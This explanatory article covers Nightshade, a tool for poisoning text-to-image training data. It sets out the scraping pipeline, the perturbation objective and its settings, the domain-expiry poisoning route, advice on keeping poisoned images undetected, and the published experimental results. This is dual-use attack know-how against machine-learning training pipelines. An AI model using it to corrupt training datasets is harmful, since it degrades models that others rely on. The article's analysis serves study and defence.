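# Nightshade and the poisoning of text-to-image training data by image owners

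## Scraped images, text-to-image training and the idea of poisoning

Nightshade is a free program that makes faint changes to a digital picture so that an image generator trained on it learns something false. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E learn to produce pictures from written prompts by training on millions or billions of captioned images, which their makers have largely gathered from the web, usually without asking the owners. If a model trains on enough doctored pictures of dogs, it may respond to the prompt "a photo of a dog" with a picture of a cat. Computer scientists call this data poisoning. The targeted word or short phrase (here "dog") is the concept, and the unrelated thing that the model draws instead (here a cat) is the destination concept.

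Six computer scientists at the University of Chicago developed the method and first described it in an October 2023 preprint, *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). The app for artists followed on 18 January 2024, according to the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024). The peer-reviewed paper appeared later that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

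### The owner's problem

An artist who wants no part in training could take everything offline, but few can afford to. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and found that over 95% of the artists posted work online. Of those, 53% expected to reduce or remove what they had posted, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought the retreat would significantly affect their careers. (The survey spread through artists' own community groups, so it probably over-represents people who were already worried.)

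Image owners can also ask AI companies not to use their work. A site owner can publish a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated crawlers should stay out of, and some AI companies keep opt-out lists where owners can register their works. Shan and colleagues point out in the Nightshade paper that compliance is voluntary and outsiders have no good way to verify it. Ben Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" in the Big Brains podcast episode *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, because companies need not respect them and nobody can prove that a particular picture went into a model.

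That last point applies more to some models than to others. In *Meet Nightshade*, an article for the news site The Markup, Keegan describes his surprise at finding some of his own pictures in a training set. Owners can find this out when the trainer publishes a list of its images. Most of the companies behind the early image generators published no such list, which is one reason Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) gave in *LAION-5B* for building their own public collection. Even with a public list, owners find out only after their images have been scraped. Owners who poison their images assume that the scraping will happen anyway.

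### From web page to training set

When someone posts a photograph of a dog on their website, the page's code may include alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to visually impaired visitors. In a scraped dataset, this text becomes the photograph's caption.

To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues looked for images with alt text in Common Crawl, a public archive whose snapshots each cover about three billion web pages. They discarded image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. Then they ran the remaining pairs through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when a description fits a picture. They dropped English pairs with a similarity score below 0.28. The CLIP step removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs, leaving 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them in English.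 The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of these pairs.

So the main filter checks whether the caption and picture roughly match. It does not check ownership, and Shan and colleagues observe in the Glaze paper that copyrighted work passes like any other.

LAION-5B is only a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that anyone who controls an address can change the image behind it after the list is published, while the caption in the list stays the same. They calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller set of 400 million image-caption pairs. That share is about 40,000 images. An artist can do the same thing on a personal site by replacing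 an original image with an altered copy, without having to buy a domain.

The trick does not affect copies that trainers already hold, as Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, confirmed to Keegan. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a digital fingerprint of the original file. These checks would catch a swapped picture but not a new one altered before it was first posted.

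### What the model does with the pair

Nightshade targets latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion made it popular. Working directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, so an image encoder first compresses the photograph $x$ into a smaller grid of numerical features, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$ that gives the design its name. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The encoder is meant to drop detail that the eye would miss and keep the rest. A matching decoder turns grids back into pictures.

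A text encoder does a similar job on the caption. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a list of numbers. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the rest of the model. According to *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), the usual practice since then has been to use ready-made versions of both encoders and keep them fixed while the model trains. All the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, for instance, share a single image encoder. This matters for poisoning because anyone with a copy of that encoder can work out in advance which features a trainer's system will extract from a given picture.

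The part that does the learning is the denoising network. During training, the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the compressed image, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen step $t$, and the network has to predict what noise went in. It receives the noisy grid $z_t$, the step number and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. The training objective is the average squared error of its guess:

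$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, which each round of training adjusts slightly to reduce the error. When the noise is heavy, very little of the dog is left, and the caption is the best clue to what the noise hides. The network therefore makes smaller errors if it learns what images captioned "dog" tend to contain. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to remove the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt, and passes the result to the decoder.

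The caption enters the network through cross-attention, a mechanism that connects each location in the image grid with each token of the text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes it in the same way as the original papers: the image features act as queries, and the text supplies keys and values. In symbols,

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

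where $Q$ holds one row of numbers per image location, $K$ one row per token, and $d$ is the length of a row. The softmax function turns the raw matching scores at each location into positive weights that add up to one. The entry $M_{ij}$ is then the weight of token $j$ at location $i$, and the mechanism passes on the product $MV$, a mixture of the tokens' values $V$ in those proportions.

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) mapped the cross-attention weights in Imagen, a Google model, and saw that the weights for a bear's pixels were concentrated on the word "bear". When they kept the maps fixed and changed a word in the prompt, the object changed but the composition was preserved. This is decent evidence that cross-attention connects words to regions of the image, and that the maps are more than a by-product.

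Training adjusts parameters in the formulas that produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and much of the link between "dog" and the look of dogs forms there. The denoising network receives the compressed features and the encoded caption, not the photograph itself. If the features are those of a cat and the caption reads "dog", training strengthens the link between the word and the look of cats, whatever a person would see in the original file.

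### Three training scenarios

A company can train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters, but this is slow and expensive. The Glaze paper puts the training of Stable Diffusion at more than 277 months on a single high-end processor, or about $600,000. The company can also use continued training, in which it trains a working model further on newly collected images. Shan expected firms to need this eventually, telling Keegan that a model cannot stay stuck in 2023. Both methods produce a base model, the general image generator that all its users share.

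Fine-tuning is done on a much smaller scale, when someone downloads an open base model and adapts a private copy to one artist or subject. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues report that as few as 20 works are enough, and that fine-tuning took an average of 18.3 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. Any poisoned images among those works affect that copy but not the base model. (Some authors, including Ding and colleagues, also use "fine-tuning" for continued training of the base model.) Nightshade targets the base model, whether its makers train it from scratch or continue from an earlier version.

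### Dirty labels and clean labels

The crudest way to poison a training set is dirty-label poisoning, which pairs images with wrong captions. For example, someone could post many photographs of cats with the alt text "a picture of a dog". Shan called this trivial in the interview with Keegan, and conceded that the poisoned images are fairly easy to remove because people and many automated systems can tell that the captions are wrong. The CLIP filter in the LAION pipeline checks for this kind of mismatch.

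Clean-label poisoning is harder for a person to spot because the caption stays true. Ding and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a model to produce chandeliers when asked for birds. A dirty-label attacker pairs a real picture of a chandelier with the word "bird". A clean-label attacker alters a picture of a bird so slightly that it still looks like a bird, but its compressed features are close to those of a chandelier. Both pairs have much the same effect on the denoising network, but a human checker would catch only the dirty-label one.

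The idea is older than modern image generators. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it against classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and they already suggested leaving the images on the web for a scraper to collect. Their recipe was to look for a picture $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

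where $f$ extracts a network's internal features, $t$ is the picture that the attacker wants misclassified, and $b$ is an innocent picture from another category. The first term pulls the poisoned image towards $t$ in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like $b$. The number $\beta$ sets the balance. In a test with dogs and fish, one such image among about 1,800 was enough to get its target misclassified in all 1,099 trials. That was a favourable case, because only the last layer of the network was open to retraining and it had more adjustable weights than there were training images. With every layer open, the attack took about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended clean-label poisoning to classifiers trained from random starting values.

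People often confuse Nightshade with Glaze, an earlier tool from the same Chicago laboratory that also relies on faint alterations. Glaze protects one artist's style against fine-tuning by shifting the features of a painting towards another style, so that a model fine-tuned on the artist's work imitates the wrong one. Shan and colleagues stress in the Nightshade paper that this assumes most of the images used for fine-tuning are protected, which is plausible for 20 works by one person but unrealistic for a base model. The requirement is a little looser in practice, since 87.2% of the artists who judged the results in the Glaze study still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of the works carried it. Nightshade does not protect an artist's style, so the University of Chicago advises artists at risk of imitation to apply Glaze after Nightshade before posting their images.

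### Why large training sets looked safe

Before Nightshade, the usual view was that base models were too big to poison. Shan and colleagues write that in earlier work on classifiers, an attacker had to control about 5% of the training data for some kinds of attack and 20% for others. For the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B, that would mean about 116 million to 464 million images, more than any group of artists could supply. Neural networks are also robust to random label errors, as Carlini and colleagues note, and web-scale datasets already contain many bad captions.

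There were exceptions. The poisoned frogs and fish made up no more than about 0.1% of their training sets, and Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that worked at 0.001%. But these attacks had narrow aims, such as getting one particular picture misclassified or planting a hidden trigger. An artist who wants "dog" to stop working has to spoil the model's response to every ordinary prompt about dogs, which looks much harder.

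Shan and colleagues replied that the 5% and 20% figures, even if right, were shares of the wrong total. A model learns what "dog" means mainly from images whose captions mention dogs, and the images for any single concept are a tiny part of the training data. They argued that poisoned images need to be numerous only relative to that part, and that the other two billion pairs hardly matter.

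## How a Nightshade image is made

Even a tiny fraction of two billion pairs is a lot of images, and someone who posts altered images cannot know which of them a scraper will collect, or when. Shan and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needed as few images as possible. They also wanted the images to get past human checkers and automatic filters, which rules out dirty labels.

Glaze was an obvious starting point because it already shifted a picture's features without changing its look very much, but it worked poorly as a poison. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), reports that a successful attack with Glaze-style alterations took 800 images, about as many as plain dirty-label poisoning. Shifting the features can hide the mismatch between caption and picture, but making the poison stronger requires another technique.

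In Nightshade it comes from a careful choice of captions and of cats. The program first puts together the strongest dirty-label pairs it can, with pictures of cats and captions about dogs, and then disguises them as clean-label pairs. For this it needs a pool of ordinary captioned dog pictures, a destination concept, an open-source image generator and a limit on how visible the changes may be. (In their experiments, Shan and colleagues drew the destination at random from the same category as the concept, so that objects turned into other objects and art styles into other styles.)

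### Captions about dogs and little else

A web caption can mention a dog but be mostly about something else. A picture captioned "holiday cottage in Wales, sea view, dogs welcome" probably shows a cottage, and a network trained on the pair learns almost nothing about dogs. The caption "a photo of a dog" is much more useful to a poisoner, because the network has almost nothing except "dog" to connect with the picture.

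Nightshade finds such captions with the generator's own text encoder. It encodes the word "dog" and every caption in the pool, and compares them by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the list of numbers for a caption and $v$ is the list for "dog". A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The program keeps the 5,000 captions with the highest values and picks one at random for each poisoned image. It picks at random because trainers could otherwise repeat the ranking and work out which pictures to throw away.

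The figure of 5,000 is slightly puzzling because Shan and colleagues also give it as the size of the whole pool in their experiments, in which case the ranking would remove nothing. They may have meant 5,000 pairs for each concept, since 5,000 random pictures from the web would include only a few dogs. They took the pool from parts of LAION-5B outside LAION-Aesthetic, the subset that supplied most of the training data for the models they attacked. Those models were therefore probably not trained on the unaltered originals.

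### Generated cats as targets

Next, the program prompts the generator with "a photo of a cat", once for each chosen caption. For an art style, the prompt is "a painting in style of" followed by the destination style. Shan and colleagues call the resulting images anchor images. They serve only as targets, and nobody posts them online.

Cats generated from one plain prompt are a better choice than real photographs, partly because they are much more alike. Real photographs show cats in all sorts of poses and settings, and if a kitten is half hidden in a laundry basket, the picture's features come as much from the laundry as from the kitten. The generated cats are also close to what the model already produces for the word "cat", so training only has to attach a familiar kind of picture to a different word.

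Paired with the dog captions, these cats would probably make a strong poison already, but an obvious one.

### Altering the dog photograph

So the program goes back to the real photograph that came with each chosen caption. It crops the photograph to a square of 512 by 512 pixels, picks one of the generated cats, and looks for a small change to the pixels that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a) \rVert^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0)$$

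The dog photograph is $x$, and the change made to it is $\delta$, which has one number for each colour value of each pixel. The poisoned image is $x + \delta$. The image encoder is $F$, and the generated cat image is $x_a$. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the cat image.

The second term keeps the change hard to see. It uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures how different two pictures look, in this case the photograph before and after the change. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at several depths, using weights that researchers fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Raw pixel differences are a worse measure because shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can alter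 nearly every value without visibly changing the picture.

The budget $p$ is the LPIPS score that the change may reach without penalty, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily any excess is penalised. Shan and colleagues used $p = 0.07$. If an altered photograph scores 0.05, the penalty is zero and the program can keep altering it to match the cat more closely. If it scores 0.09, the penalty is $0.02\alpha$, which counts against any improvement in the match. The poison-frog recipe penalised every departure from the innocent picture, and Shafahi and colleagues measured that departure in raw pixels.

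A budget of 0.07 lies between the 0.05 and 0.1 that Shan's dissertation uses to illustrate Glaze. Nightshade's developers faced the same trade-off as in the Glaze study, where larger budgets gave better protection but made artists less willing to post the altered images.

The search adjusts the picture and keeps the encoder fixed, the reverse of training, in which the network is adjusted and the pictures stay the same. At each step, the software calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the objective, then adjusts all the pixels to lower it. Shan and colleagues ran 500 of these steps with Adam, a standard optimisation method that adapts the step size for each value separately. This took an average of 94 seconds per image on an Nvidia Titan RTX, a high-end graphics card, so a batch of 100 would take just over two and a half hours. When the search ends, the program stores the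 altered photograph with its original caption, discards that cat image and moves on to the next caption.

Such a faint change can move the features of a dog towards those of a cat partly because the encoder in Stable Diffusion compresses the picture heavily. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, which the encoder reduces to 16,384, or one for every 48. Many different changes to the pixels would therefore shift the features in much the same way, and the search can settle on one that people hardly see. The formula brings the features only as close to the cat's as the budget allows, and a busy photograph may leave more room for change than a plain one.

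### Why a poisoned image counts for more than an ordinary one

Each time a network trains on an image, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Ordinary dog pictures vary in breed, background, style and caption quality. Shan and colleagues argue that the gradients from these pictures point in different directions and partly cancel, so the network learns the word "dog" slowly. Poisoned images have plain captions and features all shifted towards nearly the same cat, so their gradients mostly point the same way and add up.

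As a small example with invented numbers, suppose that training adjusts only two parameters and that every image pushes on them with a total strength of 1. A positive push on the first parameter makes the prompt "dog" more likely to produce a dog, and a negative push makes it more likely to produce a cat. The second parameter stands for everything else, such as the background.

| Image captioned "dog" | Push on first parameter | Push on second parameter |
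|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Dog in a kitchen | +0.60 | −0.80 |
| Crowd with a dog's tail just visible | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| Dog-show portrait | +0.60 | −0.80 |
| **Total of four clean images** | **+1.20** | **0** |
| First poisoned image | −0.96 | +0.28 |
| Second poisoned image | −0.96 | −0.28 |
| **Total of two poisoned images** | **−1.92** | **0** |

The two poisoned images outweigh the four clean ones, although all six push equally hard. On average, a clean image contributes 0.3 towards "dog", while a poisoned one contributes 0.96 towards "cat". At those rates, 32 poisoned images would more than offset 100 clean ones.

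More generally, if $n$ images have an average push of $\mu$, their total push is about $n\mu$, plus a random remainder that grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. In a large dataset the remainder hardly matters, so the total depends mainly on the average push, which is small when the images push in conflicting directions. Real gradients, however, have as many entries as the network has parameters, and "towards cat" is not the exact opposite of "towards dog".

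Shan and colleagues did not directly compare the gradients of clean and poisoned images, so this explanation is an inference. The best indirect evidence for it is Glaze's failure as a poison. Both methods shift an image's features, but Nightshade needs roughly a tenth as many images as dirty-label poisoning, while Glaze-style alterations need about as many as dirty-label poisoning. Glaze moves each painting towards a restyled copy of itself, with the composition mostly intact, so its targets are nearly as varied as the paintings, which fits the explanation well. But the two methods also differ in their captions and in what they were designed to change, so the comparison cannot show that the agreement of gradients is the cause.

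Theory also gives some reason for caution, because a network that minimised the training objective perfectly would reproduce whatever mixture was in its training data. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "dog" had the features of cats, the network would draw a cat about one time in ten when asked for a dog, however consistent those features were. A minority of poisoned images can make it draw cats most of the time only if real training falls well short of this ideal. It may well do so, especially when a company trains for a limited time, but only experiments can show by how much.

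### Why the alteration is aimed at the image encoder

Attacking the denoising network directly has drawbacks, even though it is the part that learns the false association. Mist, another tool for protecting images, does something like this. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that Mist looks for alterations that disrupt the removal of noise, and that these tend to be more visible than Glaze's. Attacking a base model this way is also difficult because the denoising network changes throughout training, and nobody outside the company has the version that will eventually train on the picture.

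The image encoder is an easier target because it usually stays fixed during training. If an altered image of a dog has cat-like features under that encoder at the start, it will still have them at the end.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion* (2025) describes the leading ways of poisoning image generators as largely recycled from earlier attacks. It traces Glaze to an attack on the variational autoencoder, the type of network that Stable Diffusion uses as its image encoder. Nightshade's final step belongs to the same family of attacks. The method is new mainly in how it chooses captions and targets before that step.

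The weak point is the assumption that $F$, the encoder on the poisoner's computer, is the same as the trainer's encoder or at least responds to the alteration in a similar way. In their main tests, Shan and colleagues used a clean copy of the model under attack, which is the most favourable case. This is realistic for open models, because anyone can download the encoder, but the makers of closed models may use an encoder that no outsider has. The alteration then has to carry over from one encoder to another, which Shan and colleagues also tested, with encouraging results. If it does not carry over, the trainer's encoder will extract the features of a dog, and the poisoned image becomes an ordinary training picture of slightly lower quality.

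The alteration also has to survive any changes made to the file before it reaches the trainer's encoder. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted when the app came out, the developers said that the effects persist after cropping, compression, added noise and even a photograph of the screen, because the alteration is not a watermark or a hidden message. That may be broadly right, but the developers did not say how much each of these operations weakens the effects. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to do any resizing before they run the program, to "maximize the effects", which suggests that some of these operations do weaken them a little.

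### The app and its settings

The published algorithm starts with a caption and uses the photograph paired with it. Artists already have a picture, so the app starts with the image. According to the guide, it analyses the image and suggests a tag, a single term for the main subject, which the user can correct. A photo of a girl in a forest should get the tag "girl", but a picture of Supergirl should get "supergirl". Each image poisons only one concept. The guide also recommends putting the tag in the alt text, in a caption or elsewhere near the picture, because the poison only works if the scraper collects the tag with the image.

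The tag also helps different artists' images push a model in the same direction. In the laboratory, one program produces all the poisoned images and can give them the same target, but on the web they come from strangers. If one artist's dog pictures pushed a model towards cats and another's towards toasters, their effects would partly cancel, as those of clean images do. According to the guide, Nightshade should therefore make the same change to every image of a concept, so that, for example, all cars look like cows to a model. Consistent tagging is probably more important than it seems, because artists who tag similar pictures "dog", "puppy" and "labrador" could end up pushing in different directions.

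Two other settings control the search. Intensity sets how strong the poison is. Higher values usually make the changes more visible, so intensity plays much the same role as the budget $p$. Render quality sets how long the program searches for the best poison at that intensity, presumably by changing the number of optimisation steps.

The developers warn that Nightshade's changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as MediaNama (2024) reported. Brushwork, fur or foliage can hide small irregularities that would stand out in a clear sky. This puts people who draw comics or flat digital illustrations at a disadvantage. The developers included a low-intensity setting for those who care most about how their work looks, and pointed out, in a passage quoted in Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment*, that choosing it does the owner no harm. Unlike a low setting in Glaze, which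 leaves an artist's own style exposed, a low setting in Nightshade only reduces the image's contribution to a collective effort.

Martin and colleagues, who have no connection with the Chicago team, found that both tools produce structured patterns that follow the content of the image, rather than evenly spread noise. The patterns are concentrated along the directions in which the picture already varies most. This structure helps to explain why the changes are hard to see in a detailed picture, and it may also help software to detect them. They also found that altered images still grouped mainly by what they depicted. They measured this in the internal features of a detection program, so the result does not show how far Nightshade moves a picture of a dog towards a cat in the encoder of an image generator.

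Using both tools on an image leaves more visible artefacts because their changes interfere with each other. When Nightshade was released, the University of Chicago said it was testing a combined version. In the meantime, the guide suggests keeping the image in PNG format, which loses no detail, until both tools have finished, and then compressing it to JPG.

Speed depends largely on the computer. The Windows version can use a graphics card, but only certain Nvidia models with more than 4 GB of memory, and it has trouble with some popular cheaper ones. For computers without a suitable card, the guide mentions jobs of 20 minutes, much longer than 94 seconds. These can take up to five hours if other large programs are using up the memory. An illustrator who makes a few pieces a month could tolerate this, but probably not someone with an archive of several thousand photographs. The team had already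 learned from Glaze that many artists work mainly on mobile devices and that few own powerful graphics hardware. In response, the University of Chicago set up WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on rented servers.

The guide also advises against announcing on social media or in an online gallery that a picture contains Nightshade, because trainers could then easily find it and filter it out. Following this advice makes it harder to deter scrapers with a warning.

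The developers expected AI companies to find ways around Nightshade eventually, according to MediaNama. The newest version on the University of Chicago's download page is 1.0.2, from April 2024, which fixed a fault on Mac computers. The project's home page now announces Glaze releases up to version 2.2 but no newer version of Nightshade. If Nightshade still relies on the encoder it had in 2024, its effect on later models depends on how similar their encoders are to that one.

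## Training experiments on how many poisoned images are needed

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade by poisoning the training data of image generators and counting how often the output was wrong. They chose 121 concepts: 91 common objects, such as "dog" and "car", and 30 art styles, such as "cubism". In each single-concept experiment, they poisoned only one of these concepts in a model's training data.

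### Four models and two ways of scoring them

The Nightshade experiments included one model trained from scratch, a latent diffusion model. Its training data was one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web images with cleaned-up alt text. This is a very small training set by commercial standards.

The other three were finished models that anyone could download: Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, from a research group at Stability AI. To imitate continued training, Shan and colleagues updated each of these on 100,000 images from LAION-5B. (The appendix to their paper gives 50,000 instead. This matters a little, because 100 poisoned images are 0.1% of the larger update and 0.2% of the smaller one.)

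After training, each model generated 1,000 images from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", starting from different random noise each time. CLIP matched each image to the object or style that fitted it best. The attack success rate is the share of images that CLIP matched to anything other than the poisoned concept. This rate was below 8% for the unpoisoned models, so a few percentage points of any success rate are ordinary error.

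As a check on CLIP, 185 people recruited online each rated 20 images on how accurately the prompt described them. An image counted as a success for the attack if it received one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale.

Both measures record only whether the dog is missing, so a cat and an unrecognisable smear each count as a success. This suits an owner who wants the word to stop working, but the figures do not show how often the destination concept appears.

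### How many images each kind of poison took

Shan and colleagues used plain dirty-label poisoning as the benchmark for Nightshade.

| Kind of poison | Model | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (raters) |
| Dirty-label | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (raters) |
| Dirty-label | Three updated models | 750 | About 85% |
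| Dirty-label | Three updated models | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | SDXL | 100 | 85% |
| Nightshade | All four | 200 | Over 84% |

Nightshade did much better than wrong captions or Glaze-style alterations (about 800 images). Images beyond the first 50 added fairly little to its effect.

The dirty-label results are surprising enough. The data for the model trained from scratch contained an average of 2,260 clean images for each concept, so 500 poisoned ones made up

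$$\frac{500}{500 + 2{,}260} \approx 18\%$$

of the images for that concept. A network that reproduced its training data perfectly would therefore have drawn the wrong thing about 18% of the time, and the measured rate was 77%. With Nightshade the gap is wider still, because 50 images are only about 2% of the total for a concept. So real training does fall well short of the ideal, at least at this scale.

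Some of the gap probably comes from how the images are counted. Many of the 2,260 captions may mention a dog only in passing, like the one for the holiday cottage. If so, far fewer than 2,260 images teach the network much about dogs. The test prompt may also favour the poison, since "a photo of a dog" is very close to the captions that Nightshade selects. Neither effect is negligible, but I would not expect either to turn 2% into 70%.

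Even the pictures that still passed as dogs often had extra legs or other faults. Shan and colleagues' raters judged 40% of these pictures usable after the model was trained on 25 poisoned images, and 20% after it was trained on 50. The success rate therefore understates the damage when there are few poisoned images, because it leaves out unusable pictures that still pass as dogs.

Shan and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they wrote that fewer than 100 poisoned images could completely control a prompt in SDXL. At 100 poisoned images, about one generated picture in seven still passed as the original concept. For 200 poisoned images on SDXL, the paper reports a 96% success rate in a table about related concepts and 91% in a table about transfer between models. With 1,000 generated images, chance variation should be only about one percentage point, so the two tables probably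 reflect different training runs or different selections of concepts. Whatever the cause, a five-point gap between results in this paper does not mean much.

### Why a million earlier pictures gave little protection

Dirty-label poisoning took only a few hundred more images on the three finished models than on the model trained from scratch, and Nightshade took about the same number. This was true even though the finished models had already learned each concept from an average of about 986,000 clean images, more than 400 times as many as the model trained from scratch.

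The likely reason is that the earlier pictures take no part in the update. They shaped the model's starting parameters, but only the new images change those parameters during continued training. The relevant number is therefore how many clean pictures of dogs are among the 100,000 new images. There would be about 226 if the LAION sample mentioned each concept as often as Conceptual Captions did. Then 100 Nightshade images would make up nearly a third of the new pictures for the concept, and 200 would make up almost half. If the update contained only 50,000 images, as the appendix states, 100 would be enough to make up almost half.

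This estimate is rough because the two collections differ, but it makes the result both easier to believe and narrower. A hundred images can overturn what a model learned from a million if they are part of a small update. The experiment does not show that a hundred could outweigh a million within the same training run, which is the harder problem for anyone hoping to poison a model trained on web-scale data.

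### Poison made with a different model

Since artists often won't have a copy of the trainer's model, Shan and colleagues also made poison with each of the four models and tested it on the other three. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. The lowest rate came from poison made with the small model trained from scratch and tested on SDXL. Poison made with SDXL worked best, with a success rate of at least 88% on every other model. They suggest that a better model extracts features that other models are more likely to share.

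The result is good news for artists, but the test was easier than it looks because the models have similar image encoders. Ding and colleagues explain that the Stable Diffusion 2 models use the same encoder as the 1.x versions, and that SDXL uses the same design with retrained parameters. An alteration that works against one of these encoders has a good chance of working against another.

The poison worked about as well on DeepFloyd as on the other models. Unlike them, DeepFloyd works directly on pixels, starting with images of only 64 by 64, and has no image encoder of the kind that Nightshade is designed to fool. Shrinking a photograph that far should also average out much of a faint alteration. The usual account of how Nightshade works does not explain this result, so this part of the experiment would be worth repeating.

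The Chicago researchers have since become more cautious about transfer. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write that clean-label poison computed for one model will probably have little effect on others. Several of them had also worked on the Nightshade paper, which reported stronger transfer, at 72% to 90%. They did not run a new transfer test to support the remark, so the older measurements remain the better evidence for the models they cover. The remark may well be right for models with unrelated encoders.

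### Longer prompts and further clean training

Because people rarely type just "a photo of a dog", Shan and colleagues also tried the poisoned SDXL on more elaborate prompts. These put the subject in a new setting, showed it from another angle, asked for it in a particular artist's style or changed one of its properties (a blue dog, for instance). The success rate stayed at around 90%. This largely rules out the possibility that the poison works only on prompts that resemble the captions of the poisoned images, although all of these prompts still named the concept.

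The Nightshade paper also tested whether the effect would wear off with further training on clean images alone. For a model poisoned with 500 images, the attack success rate was still 84% after training on 200,000 clean images.

By the same rough estimate, 200,000 clean images would include about 450 of dogs, the poisoned concept. That is nearly as many as the 500 poisoned images, yet they did not undo the damage. In the original attack, a smaller number of poisoned images had overridden a much larger amount of earlier training. This asymmetry fits the idea that poisoned images push the model in a consistent direction, while the effects of ordinary images partly cancel out. However, 500 poisoned images is a high number, two and a half times the largest in the table, and 200,000 clean images is little training for a commercial model. The result shows that the poison does not fade quickly,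 but not whether a model poisoned with 50 or 100 images would recover sooner, or what effect several million clean images would have.

### Later experiments by the Chicago group

Ding and colleagues, at the same laboratory, repeated the basic attack in a study of how poisoning affects cross-attention. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 images, 200 of them poisoned, and compared three versions of the model: one clean, one poisoned to associate "fish" with bicycles, and one poisoned to associate "bird" with chandeliers. They gave all three the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same starting random noise.

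The clean model and the one with poisoned fish drew birds, and their cross-attention maps for the word "bird" showed the outline of a bird. The third model drew a chandelier, and its map showed a chandelier. Because the starting noise and the prompt were identical, the training data is the only plausible cause of the difference. The maps also suggest that the poison changed the link between the word and the picture, as the theory predicts, rather than merely lowering the quality of the output. However, Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with only a few pictures and did not measure how the effect varies with the amount of poisoned data.

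Wu and colleagues tested a proper range of poison amounts on newer models. Unlike Nightshade, their method alters a picture so that captioning software misdescribes it, for example by calling a statue a cat. The trainer's own software has then, in effect, written a dirty label. For the training experiments, they used only pictures that had already fooled the software.

They updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 images and varied the number of mislabelled ones for each concept:

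| Mislabelled images per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

The curve has much the same shape as Nightshade's, rising steeply over the first 50 images and slowly afterwards. At 125 images, the success rate was 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a 2024 model that replaces the older denoising network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Newer models are therefore still easy to poison with mislabelled images. The FLUX result doesn't show whether Nightshade's own images would work, because its clean-label alteration has to change the features that the image encoder extracts, whereas a mislabelled statue has the features of a statue under any encoder.

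Wu and colleagues poisoned 25 concepts at once, so at the highest dose 3,125 of the 12,500 images, or a quarter, were poisoned. Some of the failures may come from the combined damage of 25 attacks, which the single-concept experiments avoid. Wu and colleagues also generated only ten images per concept, although averaging over 25 concepts partly makes up for this.

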